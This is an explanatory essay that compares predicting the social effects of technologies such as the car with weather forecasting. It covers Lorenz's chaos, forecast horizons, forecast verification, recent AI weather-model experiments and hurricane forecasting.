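# Why the social consequences of new technologies are hard to predict, and how far the comparison with weather forecasting holds

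## The argument and its comparison with weather forecasting

The social consequences of a technology are the changes in how people live, work or govern that follow from its use. They are separate from the technology's performance, so the social consequences of the car include commuter suburbs but not its top speed. Historians, philosophers, political scientists and science fiction writers have argued that no society can foresee such consequences in detail, and many of them explain this by comparing society with the weather.

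A technology's social consequences can be far removed from its purpose. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, cite the contraceptive pill, which let women control when they had children and went on to change norms about premarital sex and women's careers. The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* adds the bicycle, which advanced women's rights. Rahwan and colleagues want to learn of such effects earlier, and ask readers to imagine that behavioural scientists had predicted the effects of social media on mental health and democracy before social media existed, when the findings could still have guided its design and regulation. They are worried about the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people have the most power over a technology while it is new, when they also know least about what it will do.

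### The argument in six steps

The full argument has no single author. Its usual parts fit together like this:

1. Small differences grow. Some systems show chaos: tiny differences in initial conditions (the state of the system at the moment a forecast starts) grow until they decide the outcome, even though fixed rules govern each step. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this in a computer model of the weather in 1961, and societies seem to behave in a similar way.
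2. Society lacks the equations and the measurements. Weather forecasters have the physics of air and a constant supply of readings to feed into it. Nobody has equations of that kind for families, firms and parliaments, or a comparable set of readings of their present state.
3. Forecasts alter behaviour. People hear forecasts about themselves and act on them, which can make a forecast come true (self-fulfilling) or stop it from coming true (self-defeating).
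4. The forecaster is inside the system. A planner or a company that forecasts a society also belongs to it, and would have to forecast its own decisions along with everyone else's.
5. Nobody can have new knowledge early. What a technology does to a society depends on later discoveries, and, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued, anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.
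6. So plans to direct technology should be modest. People should expect to be wrong about the consequences and should keep the means to change course.

The advice at the end rests on five largely independent reasons. For instance, people could react to forecasts even in a society where small differences never grew. Only the growth of small differences clearly applies to the weather as well. Weather forecasters have the equations and the readings, the weather does not respond to their forecasts, and new discoveries do not change how rain forms. Much of the comparison's force comes from these advantages, because if weather forecasts still become unreliable within a couple of weeks, forecasters of society should expect to do worse.

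### Three things to forecast about the car

The car is the standard example, largely because science fiction writers often returned to it. Someone in the nineteenth century could have tried to forecast the invention (engineers will build a carriage that moves without a horse), its spread (millions of people will own one), or its social consequences (the owners will live, shop and court differently).

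In 1892, the car was easier to predict than its consequences. That year the American Press Association asked 74 prominent men and women to describe life a hundred years later. The Federal Highway Administration's *Don't Blame the Future* (2023) reports that their answers included electric carriages replacing horses, which was a fair guess at the machine and partly anticipated its spread. But only a few answers mentioned roads, one predicted that the trolley railway would solve urban overcrowding, and none came close to predicting the future of the car and the highway.

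How widely a machine spreads depends on things an engineer cannot learn by studying it, such as the price of fuel, the state of the roads and what people's neighbours are buying. Someone could have understood the petrol engine perfectly without knowing whether cars would remain a luxury for the rich.

Social consequences are a further step away. A traffic jam arises when many people own cars, live far enough from work to need them and set off at the same hour, not from a property of any one car. Mitchell Gordon's book *Sick Cities*, as summarised in an American Heritage review, describes how cars let millions of people in the United States live away from rapid-transit stations, and how cities then spread out, public transit nearly died and traffic jams became a nationwide problem.

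It became a saying among science fiction writers that the car was easier to predict than the traffic jam. Garson O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, quotes a 1953 essay in which Isaac Asimov wrote that predicting an automobile in 1880 is easy but that "it is very hard to predict a traffic problem". Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. The editor Gardner Dozois said in 1972 that most science fiction can predict the car, some can predict the drive-in cinema, and hardly any can predict how the drive-in will change the sexual behaviour of teenagers.

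Some forecasters did better than these remarks suggest. A forum post about a 1965 essay of Asimov's, *Asimov on science fiction*, credits H. G. Wells with having foreseen in 1901 that cars would let people move outward into suburbs. Wells had the advantage that cars already existed, so he was working from the invention to its consequences and did not have to guess both. (Asimov's own addition was the parking problem, which by 1965 no longer needed predicting.)

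### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Meteorologists have had to decide what counts as a good forecast, and their terms also apply to other subjects. A deterministic forecast names a single outcome, such as rain tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain. One dry day proves the first forecast wrong but is only weak evidence against the second, so meteorologists judge probabilistic forecasts in batches, as JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by specialists in checking forecasts, explains.

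Meteorologists check batches of forecasts for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Real forecasts miss this by varying amounts. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, the user guide of the European weather centre ECMWF, includes a three-month sample of forecasts made six days ahead. When the model gave a 90% chance of more than a millimetre of rain in a day, that much rain fell only 60% of the time.

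Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than a simple benchmark, such as the long-run average or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. The usual score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{A_{\text{forecast}} - A_{\text{benchmark}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

where each $A$ is a measure of accuracy. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that adds nothing to the benchmark scores 0. The JWGFVR guide has a made-up year of yes-or-no rain forecasts that were right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. That sounds impressive until one notices that 260 of the days were dry. Somebody who said "no rain" every morning would have been right 71% of the time, and measured against that benchmark the skill is $(304-260)/(365-260)$, about 0.42.

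It is easy to be well calibrated without skill. Rain fell on 105 days of that imaginary year, so a forecaster who gave a 29% chance of rain every day would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Skill tends to fall as forecasters look further ahead. The forecast horizon is the point beyond which a forecast does no better than the simple benchmark. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, define it more loosely as the point at which forecasts stop being good enough to be useful, and leave the user to decide what "good enough" means. The horizon for a particular day's weather is short. No weather app can predict the weather two weeks from now, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is chaos?* (2021). Petchey and colleagues point out that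 faster computers and better forecasting methods have lengthened the weather's horizon over the past few decades.

These measures are harder to apply to technologies than to rain. The car arrived only once, so nobody can check whether a single probability about it was well calibrated. Checking calibration requires a large collection of forecasts about many technologies.

### Laplace's calculating intelligence

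The idea of a forecaster that could predict any distance into the future goes back to 1814. In *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could calculate what would follow. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

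Laplace drew his evidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet returned. Laplace held that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit and that the only difference is human ignorance, so he treated probability as a measure of that ignorance. He thought human choices were just as determined, since even the freest will cannot act without a motive.

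Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. So someone who doubts that societies can foresee the effects of their technologies need not reject his determinism. Fixed laws might settle everything a society will ever do, and its members might still be unable to work it out from their rough measurements. Laplace's intelligence also tells nobody what it sees, and nothing in the essay makes it part of the world it computes, whereas a ministry that forecasts the effects of a new technology usually publishes the result and then acts on it.

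### Weather as a likeness and weather as a contrast

Writers use the weather comparison in two opposite ways. Some hold that society is like the weather. The Federal Highway Administration article likens asking historians about the distant future to asking a meteorologist what the weather will be at an outdoor wedding next year. Peter Saltzstein's *Chaos & An Unpredictable Tomorrow* lists the weather, the brain, the stock market, evolution and history as systems that can follow laws and still be unpredictable in principle.

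The political scientist Brian Klaas, in *The forces of chance*, draws heavily on the comparison with weather. In October 1926 Henry Stimson and his wife Mabel spent a short holiday in Kyoto. Nineteen years later Stimson was the US Secretary of War, and a committee had picked Kyoto as a target for the atomic bomb. Stimson pleaded with President Truman until Truman took the city off the list, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Three days later a second bomber found its target, Kokura, hidden by haze and smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead. Klaas argues that most models of social change treat details like holiday itineraries and clouds as noise, even though noise matters in a chaotic system.

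The historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts history with the weather. In a passage from *Sapiens* reproduced in the blog post *Why Study History* (2018), he agrees that history is chaotic and that very small variations produce huge differences in outcomes, but he divides chaotic systems into two kinds. Forecasts have no effect on level one chaos, which includes the weather, so forecasters can build models that take in more and more factors and produce better and better forecasts. (BusinessLIVE's *Rand’s role as a risk barometer* (2018), a newspaper editorial that borrows the distinction, acknowledges that some people may doubt the improvement.) Level two chaos reacts to predictions, and "therefore can never be predicted accurately".

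Harari uses the oil market as an example. Suppose oil costs $90 a barrel today and a computer program that everyone knows to be infallible predicts $100 for tomorrow. Traders rush to buy before the rise, and their buying pushes the price to $100 today. Nobody knows what will happen tomorrow. Harari says politics is unpredictable in the same way. He defends the experts who missed the revolutions of 1989 and the Arab Spring of 2011 by arguing that a predictable revolution never breaks out (presumably because a government that saw one coming would act first).

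Harari's division of chaos into two levels does not come from mathematics, where "chaos" refers only to the growth of small differences. A system could be sensitive to small differences without being sensitive to forecasts, or the reverse. Harari claims that history is sensitive to both.

### Hard, impossible in detail, or impossible altogether

People who call the social consequences of technology unpredictable may mean different things. The mildest claim is that prediction is hard in practice because forecasters lack data, good models or even the habit of trying. Petchey and colleagues distinguish the predictability a particular model achieves from what the best possible model of the same system would achieve. The mild claim concerns the gap between the two, which research could narrow. Although Klaas emphasizes flukes, he has some sympathy with this claim. He cites Mark Verhagen of Oxford,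 who found that 12 of 2,414 articles in a decade of the *American Economic Review* tried to make predictions. Klaas wants more researchers to try, even if chaos makes them likely to be wrong.

A stronger claim is that no forecaster, however clever or well equipped, could predict exactly what will happen, though broad features may still be predictable. Saltzstein argues that no instrument is precise enough, because even the finest probe pressed onto a number line covers a stretch of the line rather than a single point. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, concludes more generally that a little uncertainty about the starting point makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, while the statistics of the same system may remain predictable. On this view, somebody in 1900 might have foreseen that cheap cars would spread cities outward, but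 not which villages would become suburbs or in which year the roads into them would fill up. This is enough to support the advice to keep plans modest. A planner can still use forecasts, as long as the plan would work under a range of outcomes.

A different claim is that prediction is impossible altogether, so that no forecast of a technology's social consequences beats a benchmark such as "life will go on much as before". If so, the forecast horizon would be zero and planners would have no reason to consult forecasts. Harari comes closest to this claim when he writes that revolutions are unpredictable by definition. On level two chaos, though, he denies only that anyone can predict such a system "accurately", and the program in his oil example forecasts with 100 per cent accuracy. The example does not rule out a program that is right somewhat more often than the benchmark.

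## How small errors grow until a weather forecast fails

Weather can be forecast only so far ahead, and meteorologists can explain roughly why the limit falls where it does. Every forecast starts from a slightly inaccurate estimate of the current weather, and the error grows until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the time of year. Lorenz discovered this growth by accident while testing a different idea.

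### A rounding error in 1961

In the 1950s some forecasters believed that linear regression, which predicts the weather from weighted sums of past measurements, would do at least as well as any computer simulation of the atmosphere. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, describes how Lorenz tested this claim. He needed artificial weather that never repeated itself, since regression can easily reproduce a repeating pattern. He chose twelve equations for a simplified atmosphere and solved them step by step on an early desktop computer. Regression gave mediocre forecasts of this artificial weather, as he had expected.

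In 1961 Lorenz wanted to look at one stretch of this weather more closely. He stopped the computer, typed in the twelve numbers from an earlier line of the printout and started it again. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new run looked nothing like the old one. Lorenz suspected a fault in the machine until he noticed that the two runs began alike and drifted apart gradually. According to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the computer held one of the numbers in its memory as 0.785329 but printed it as 0.785. By typing in the shorter numbers, Lorenz had changed the starting point by less than one part in a thousand.

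He then looked for the simplest equations that would behave like this. The meteorologist Barry Saltzman showed him a seven-variable model of convection in which four of the variables sometimes died away, which left three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wrote the remaining system as

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \sigma(Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = X(r - Z) - Y, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - bZ$$

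The equations describe a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top, in which warm fluid rises, cools and sinks in a rolling motion. $X$ is the strength of the rolling, and its sign gives the direction. $Y$ is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid, and $Z$ measures how far the temperature departs from an even change between bottom and top. The constants stand for the type of fluid ($\sigma$), the shape of the rolls ($b$) and the strength of the heating ($r$). Lorenz used $\sigma = 10$, $b = 8/3$ and $r = 28$, which is slightly above the heating at which steady rolling becomes unstable.

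The heating never changes and the equations contain no randomness, yet the fluid's rolling alternately strengthens and weakens. These swings widen, and after about 1,650 steps of the calculation the fluid begins to reverse direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing, sometimes after two, three or more.

Lorenz found a simple way to see why nobody could predict the reversals far ahead. He plotted each peak of $Z$ against the next and saw that each peak largely determined the one after it. He then replaced the plotted curve with an idealised rule for a number $M$ between 0 and 1: if $M$ is below one half, double it, and if it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Suppose the true value is 0.300 and a forecaster measures 0.301. After one step the values are 0.600 and 0.602, and after two they are 0.800 and 0.796. The gap keeps doubling, and after seven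 steps the values are 0.400 and 0.528. Three steps later they are 0.800 and 0.224, and the forecast is worthless, even though the forecaster knew the rule perfectly and applied it without a mistake.

Lorenz also gave a general reason to expect such behaviour. A system whose values stay within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the system would then keep repeating its earlier history. So in a bounded system that never settles into repetition, small differences must grow. The atmosphere appears to be such a system, and Lorenz concluded that no method could forecast its distant future precisely unless forecasters knew the present exactly. He could not tell from this argument how far away that distant future was, and wrote, "Conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries."

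### From the growth rate to the forecast horizon

To turn Lorenz's finding into a number of days, one needs to know how quickly errors grow. While an error is small, it grows on average in proportion to its size, as a debt does at compound interest. If the error at the start is $\delta_0$, then after a time $t$ it is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. A positive $\lambda$ is the usual mark of chaos. The error doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$ days.

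Let $\Delta$ stand for natural variation, meaning the typical difference between a day's weather and the long-run average for that date. Once the error has grown to $\Delta$, the forecast does no better than the long-run average, so this is the forecast horizon $T$. Setting $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose that the initial error is 1% of natural variation and that errors double every two days. Then $\lambda = \ln 2/2$, or about 0.35 per day, and $\Delta/\delta_0 = 100$, so the horizon is $\ln 100/0.35$, about 13 days. If forecasters then measure the atmosphere ten times more accurately, they gain $\ln 10/0.35$, which is less than seven days. The next tenfold improvement brings the same gain again:

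| Initial error as a share of natural variation | Forecast horizon if errors double every two days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 days |
| 1% | 13.3 days |
| 0.1% | 19.9 days |
| 0.01% | 26.6 days |

Doubling the forecast horizon from 13 days to 27 therefore requires measurements a hundred times more accurate. A 30-day forecast would require an initial error of about one part in 33,000.

The formula is a simplification. Errors grow more slowly as they approach the size of natural variation, because two weather patterns can only differ so much. The growth rate also changes from day to day. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows this with Lorenz's three equations. From some starting points, a small uncertainty does not grow at all for a while. From others, it soon grows to include both directions in which the fluid can roll. Forecasters estimate how predictable the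 weather is on a given day by running an ensemble, which is many forecasts from slightly different starting points.

Each improvement is harder to make than the previous one, but in principle the formula sets no limit on how far ahead a forecaster with good enough measurements could predict. Lorenz came to doubt that this was true of the atmosphere.

### Why better measurements may gain only a finite time

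The three equations of 1963 describe motion of a single size. The atmosphere contains storms a thousand kilometres across, clouds within the storms and small eddies within the clouds, and all of them affect one another. In a 1972 talk on whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of large storms double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside them double faster still.

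An unnoticed error in an eddy therefore grows quickly until the forecast has the eddy completely wrong. By then the error has spread to the forecast of the surrounding cloud, where it grows more slowly, and from there it spreads to the forecast of the storm. Lorenz worked this out in a 1969 paper. In its model, forecasters could predict single clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

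Suppose now that a weather model can forecast large storms 8 days ahead. It divides the air into boxes and ignores everything smaller than a box, so its errors start at the size of the box. The forecasters buy a better computer, halve the width of the boxes and measure the air accurately at the new size. They might hope to double the horizon to 16 days, but errors in the smaller motions grow twice as fast, so they gain only 4 days. Halving the boxes again adds 2 days, then 1, and so on:

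$$8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots = \frac{8}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 16 \text{ days}$$

Even infinitely many halvings would not extend the forecast horizon past 16 days. Palmer makes the same argument with a first term of 7 days and a limit of 14. Because fixed laws govern every step, a forecaster with no error could still predict the weather any distance ahead, but one with even the slightest error at the smallest scale could predict only about two weeks ahead.

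In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue from the historical record that Lorenz used the butterfly to describe this absolute barrier. Most people now use "the butterfly effect" to mean the ordinary chaos he described in 1963, in which better measurements always help.

The total is finite only if errors in smaller motions grow sufficiently faster than errors in larger ones, which depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long to turn over. If each term in the series is 63% of the previous one, the total is about 22 days instead of 16. But if small eddies carried so little energy that they turned over no faster than large ones, each halving of eddy width would add another 8 days, and the total would grow without limit.

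*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the theory as widely accepted but the model behind Lorenz's 1969 calculation as less so. The main objection is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution normally found in three-dimensional turbulence.

If societies have the same kind of chaos as the system of 1963, enough data would let forecasters see the consequences of a technology as far ahead as they wished, though the amount of data needed would rise rapidly. If their chaos is like that of the 1969 system, forecasts have a limit that more data cannot extend. Societies certainly have many scales, from a single person to a country, and Klaas's story of the Stimsons' holiday in Kyoto shows that events at the smallest scale can occasionally decide events at a large one. But one story is not enough to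 work out how quickly errors double, and without doubling times at several scales nobody can tell whether the series for a society has a finite total.

### Where the two-week figure comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, although people often credit it to Lorenz. Charney's group reported that errors doubled every five days in an early, primitive computer model of the global atmosphere, which means they grew about sevenfold in two weeks. Extrapolation from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

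Later estimates have stayed close to the earlier one, even though the models have changed a great deal. According to Vonich and Hakim, Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend forecast skill to about 15 days in the middle latitudes, where most of Europe and the United States lie. Other researchers ran pairs of nearly identical simulations in models detailed enough to represent storm clouds. The differences within the pairs reached their maximum after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of many forecasts can keep some skill for about 23 days, because it cancels part of their random error.

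These estimates measure different things, so they do not contradict one another. A tropical forecast can stay useful for longer than a European one, and an ensemble's average can remain slightly informative after every forecast in the ensemble has failed. All the estimates come from models, nearly all of which share the same physics. If real small-scale errors spread to larger scales less easily than simulated ones do, the estimates would all be too short.

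### Starting points that work for a month

Vonich and Hakim took weather that had already happened and asked whether any starting point close to the measured one would have led to an accurate forecast a month ahead.

They used GraphCast, an AI weather model that Google DeepMind built from records of past weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, GraphCast calculates the state six hours later, then uses its own output to take the next step. Vonich and Hakim searched for better starting points as follows:

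1. They ran a two-day forecast from the standard estimate of the weather on the starting date.
2. They compared the forecast with the recorded weather at every six-hour step and added up the errors.
3. They calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would change the total error, and shifted all the numbers in the direction that reduced it.
4. They repeated this up to a hundred times, lengthened the forecast by three days and went on from the improved starting state.

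Written as a formula, the third step is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the starting state after $i$ adjustments, $L$ is the total error and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the ordinary starting points, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the dates they repeated the search with more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather instead of 14. These forecasts kept statistically detectable skill for 33 days. By the stricter threshold that meteorologists commonly use for practical skill, they lasted 27.5 days.

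Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the recorded weather for the rest of March to find the right starting point for 1 March. Their adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the current weather, so a forecaster relying on ordinary observations could not have told the good starting point from many bad ones nearby.

Little of the improvement carries over to new dates. Some of the adjustments were similar throughout the year, and on average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, the large loop in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. A forecaster could apply that average correction in advance, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to the ordinary starting points, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to one date, and the temperature and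 wind adjustments for dates a day or two apart had little in common.

The experiment still bears on the theoretical limit. In a chaotic system of the 1963 kind, it would be no surprise if a good model could follow the weather from the true starting point, which always exists. On the 1969 view, no starting point should let a coarse model do this. GraphCast does not represent single clouds, and the version in this experiment divides the globe into boxes one degree wide, about 110 kilometres at the equator. On that view, errors from everything it leaves out should have ruined its large-scale forecasts within about two weeks, however well it started. Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, and that errors in the large-scale picture mostly determine how long a forecast lasts.

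Another explanation is that the adjustments partly compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. To test this, Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting points to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. At four days the error fell by 21% on average, against 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may account for some of the gap. But the test suggests that a good share of the improvement belongs to GraphCast and not to a truer picture of the atmosphere. (Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, which shows how misleading one case can be.)

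The starting points are unlikely to have simply stored the answers, because Vonich and Hakim could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they were trying to match. So the result is fairly good evidence that large-scale weather is in principle predictable more than two weeks ahead, and weaker evidence that the limit is near 30 days.

### AI weather models without a butterfly effect

There is another reason to be cautious about evidence from AI models. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether such models reproduce the butterfly effect. As Palmer explains, the effect is hard to see in ordinary forecasts. Forecasters start with large weather patterns nearly right, but their errors at scales of around a kilometre are already almost as large as they can be, so they can hardly grow.

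Selz and Craig therefore divided the usual initial errors by 1,000 and ran pairs of forecasts that differed only by these amounts. The small-scale differences grew explosively in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer concluded that AI forecasting systems lack the physics of the butterfly effect, and suggested that they could not have learned it from data in which the small-scale errors are already at their maximum.

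Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI weather models learn from records that describe the atmosphere at intervals of hours and in boxes tens of kilometres wide, so the records leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow most quickly.

Nobody has complete records of the atmosphere, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale disturbances. They built neural networks of identical design and varied only the training data. Networks trained on the slow variables alone, at widely spaced moments, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on every variable at every step of the simulation, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the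 equations themselves, and the forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The networks with less information forecast better because they learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking each one. Similarly, an insurer can forecast next year's number of car accidents without knowing who will crash, and would gain nothing from trying to simulate every driver.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With shorter steps, the growth of tiny errors looked more like the butterfly effect, and the time over which forecasts were useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. These results are harder to interpret than those from Lorenz 96, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to accumulate, and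 it produced more small-scale variation than the weather records contain. The researchers therefore call its error growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim it is the real effect.

They also trained an AI model to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. It reconstructed past weather with skill for 6.5 days, against 9.1 days for a separately trained forecasting model of the same design. Such a reconstruction ought to be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and a physics-based simulation run in reverse soon becomes unstable. Both models had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that loses less information over time.

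GraphCast also learned from coarse records, so a sceptic could argue that Vonich and Hakim measured the predictability of this smoother system. They reply that they scored the forecasts against the real weather of 2020, which included the effects of small scales. If small disturbances in the real atmosphere disrupted large-scale patterns within two weeks, a smooth model should have failed to predict those patterns, whatever its starting point. This reply has some force, but it would be stronger if the starting points had worked as well in Pangu-Weather. Adjustments made with knowledge of the outcome can compensate for some of the later effects of the small scales.

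### The agreed part of the limit and the open part

All of this research is consistent with the atmosphere being chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim made tiny changes to GraphCast's starting points, the differences between the resulting forecasts also grew, doubling about once a day from the third day on. No one has found a way to forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead in real time. To forecast further ahead, forecasters have to reduce the errors in the starting point, and each extra day is harder to gain than the last.

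Meteorologists disagree about whether there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements, and about where that limit would be. Much depends on how strongly errors in small motions affect large ones. If the effect is strong, Lorenz's shrinking series describes the atmosphere and the limit is probably not far beyond two weeks. If it is weak, the limit depends mainly on errors in the large-scale picture, which forecasters can still reduce. The effect is strong in physics-based models, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that these models have known faults. It appears weak in AI models, perhaps only because of the data they were trained on. Researchers can't test the effect directly, because they can't run the real atmosphere twice, once with a particular thundercloud and once without it.

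Mathematicians have a version of the same dispute. Emanuel in 2011 and Palmer in 2024 both wrote that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, impose a finite limit on how far ahead the flow can be predicted. Palmer linked this question to a famous problem, then unsolved, of whether smooth flow under the equations always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers that problem by presenting an AI system's proof that smooth flow can break down within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof has passed a formal check in the programming language Lean. A breakdown in some flows does not mean that tiny errors overwhelm ordinary weather within a fixed number of days, so whether Lorenz's barrier exists in the atmosphere remains an open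 question.

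## What weather forecasters have that forecasters of society lack

Weather forecasters have moved steadily towards the final limit on forecasting, wherever that is. They have physical equations, dense measurements, a method for combining the two, and a score for every forecast they issue. Forecasters of society have weak versions of some of these and lack others entirely.

### How a weather service makes a forecast

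A conventional weather model applies undisputed physics. It uses Newton's laws to calculate how the air moves, and other laws to calculate changes in its mass, heat and moisture. A computer works out what happens in each box of the atmosphere over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation for the next few. Forecasts also need accurate starting measurements. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a trial forecast, worked out by hand, in which the air pressure over part of Germany changed by 145 hectopascals in six hours. The real pressure hardly changed. Richardson's equations were sound, but small errors in the wind measurements had made his starting data unusable.

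Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites now supply the measurements. These still contain errors and leave gaps, so a weather service merges them with its own latest forecast for the same moment, a step that meteorologists call data assimilation. For a single temperature, the merged estimate is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_f + K(y - x_f), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

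where $x_f$ is the forecast temperature, $y$ is the measured one, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are their typical errors. Say the last forecast gives 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a satellite measures 23°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Then $K$ is 0.2 and the merged estimate is 20.6°C. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error of the merged estimate is about 0.9 degrees, which is better than either source alone. Real systems do this for millions of numbers together. Because the equations tie wind, pressure and temperature to one another, a reading of one also improves the estimates of the others.

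The service runs an ensemble from this estimate and uses the share of runs in which a hurricane reaches a city as the chance that it will. Larger ensembles are more likely to include rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1 in 200 chance of taking a certain path, an ensemble of 50 runs has a 78% chance of missing that path, while an ensemble of 1,000 has a less than 1% chance of missing it.

Weather services check their forecasts against what happens. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US National Hurricane Center does this. Every six hours, the Center forecasts where a storm will be at several points over the next five days. After the season, it measures how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position. To judge its skill, it compares its errors with those of CLIPER5, a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the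 behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. In 2025 the Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts. Their average error was about 37 kilometres at twelve hours and 300 kilometres at five days. At two days, their errors were 72% smaller than CLIPER5's.

### A day per decade, and then AI

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved over the long run by about one day per decade. *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that by 2020 a one-week forecast was about as good as a three-day forecast had been in 1980. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the National Hurricane Center's errors in predicting a storm's position one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% in a couple of decades.

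An AI model from Google DeepMind has extended this progress. In 2025, when the Center began using AI models, it was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. In March 2026 the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy (2026) wrote that one could argue that forecasts of a storm's strength were nearing the limit of predictability, and he found the case for storm tracks more convincing still. But the model's lead grew in the 2026 season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September its track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's at five days. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast from the start that it would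 head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run 1,000 forecasts for each storm, up from 50 the year before. It works from coarse data, in boxes 28 kilometres wide, and DeepMind's researchers do not fully understand why that is enough.

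Lowry notes, however, that the model only matched the Center on storm strength, and that its early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell jumped around far more than the official ones, which is a problem for anyone planning an evacuation. The European weather centre's AI model forecast hurricane strength so poorly in 2025 that a simple long-run average would have been more accurate.

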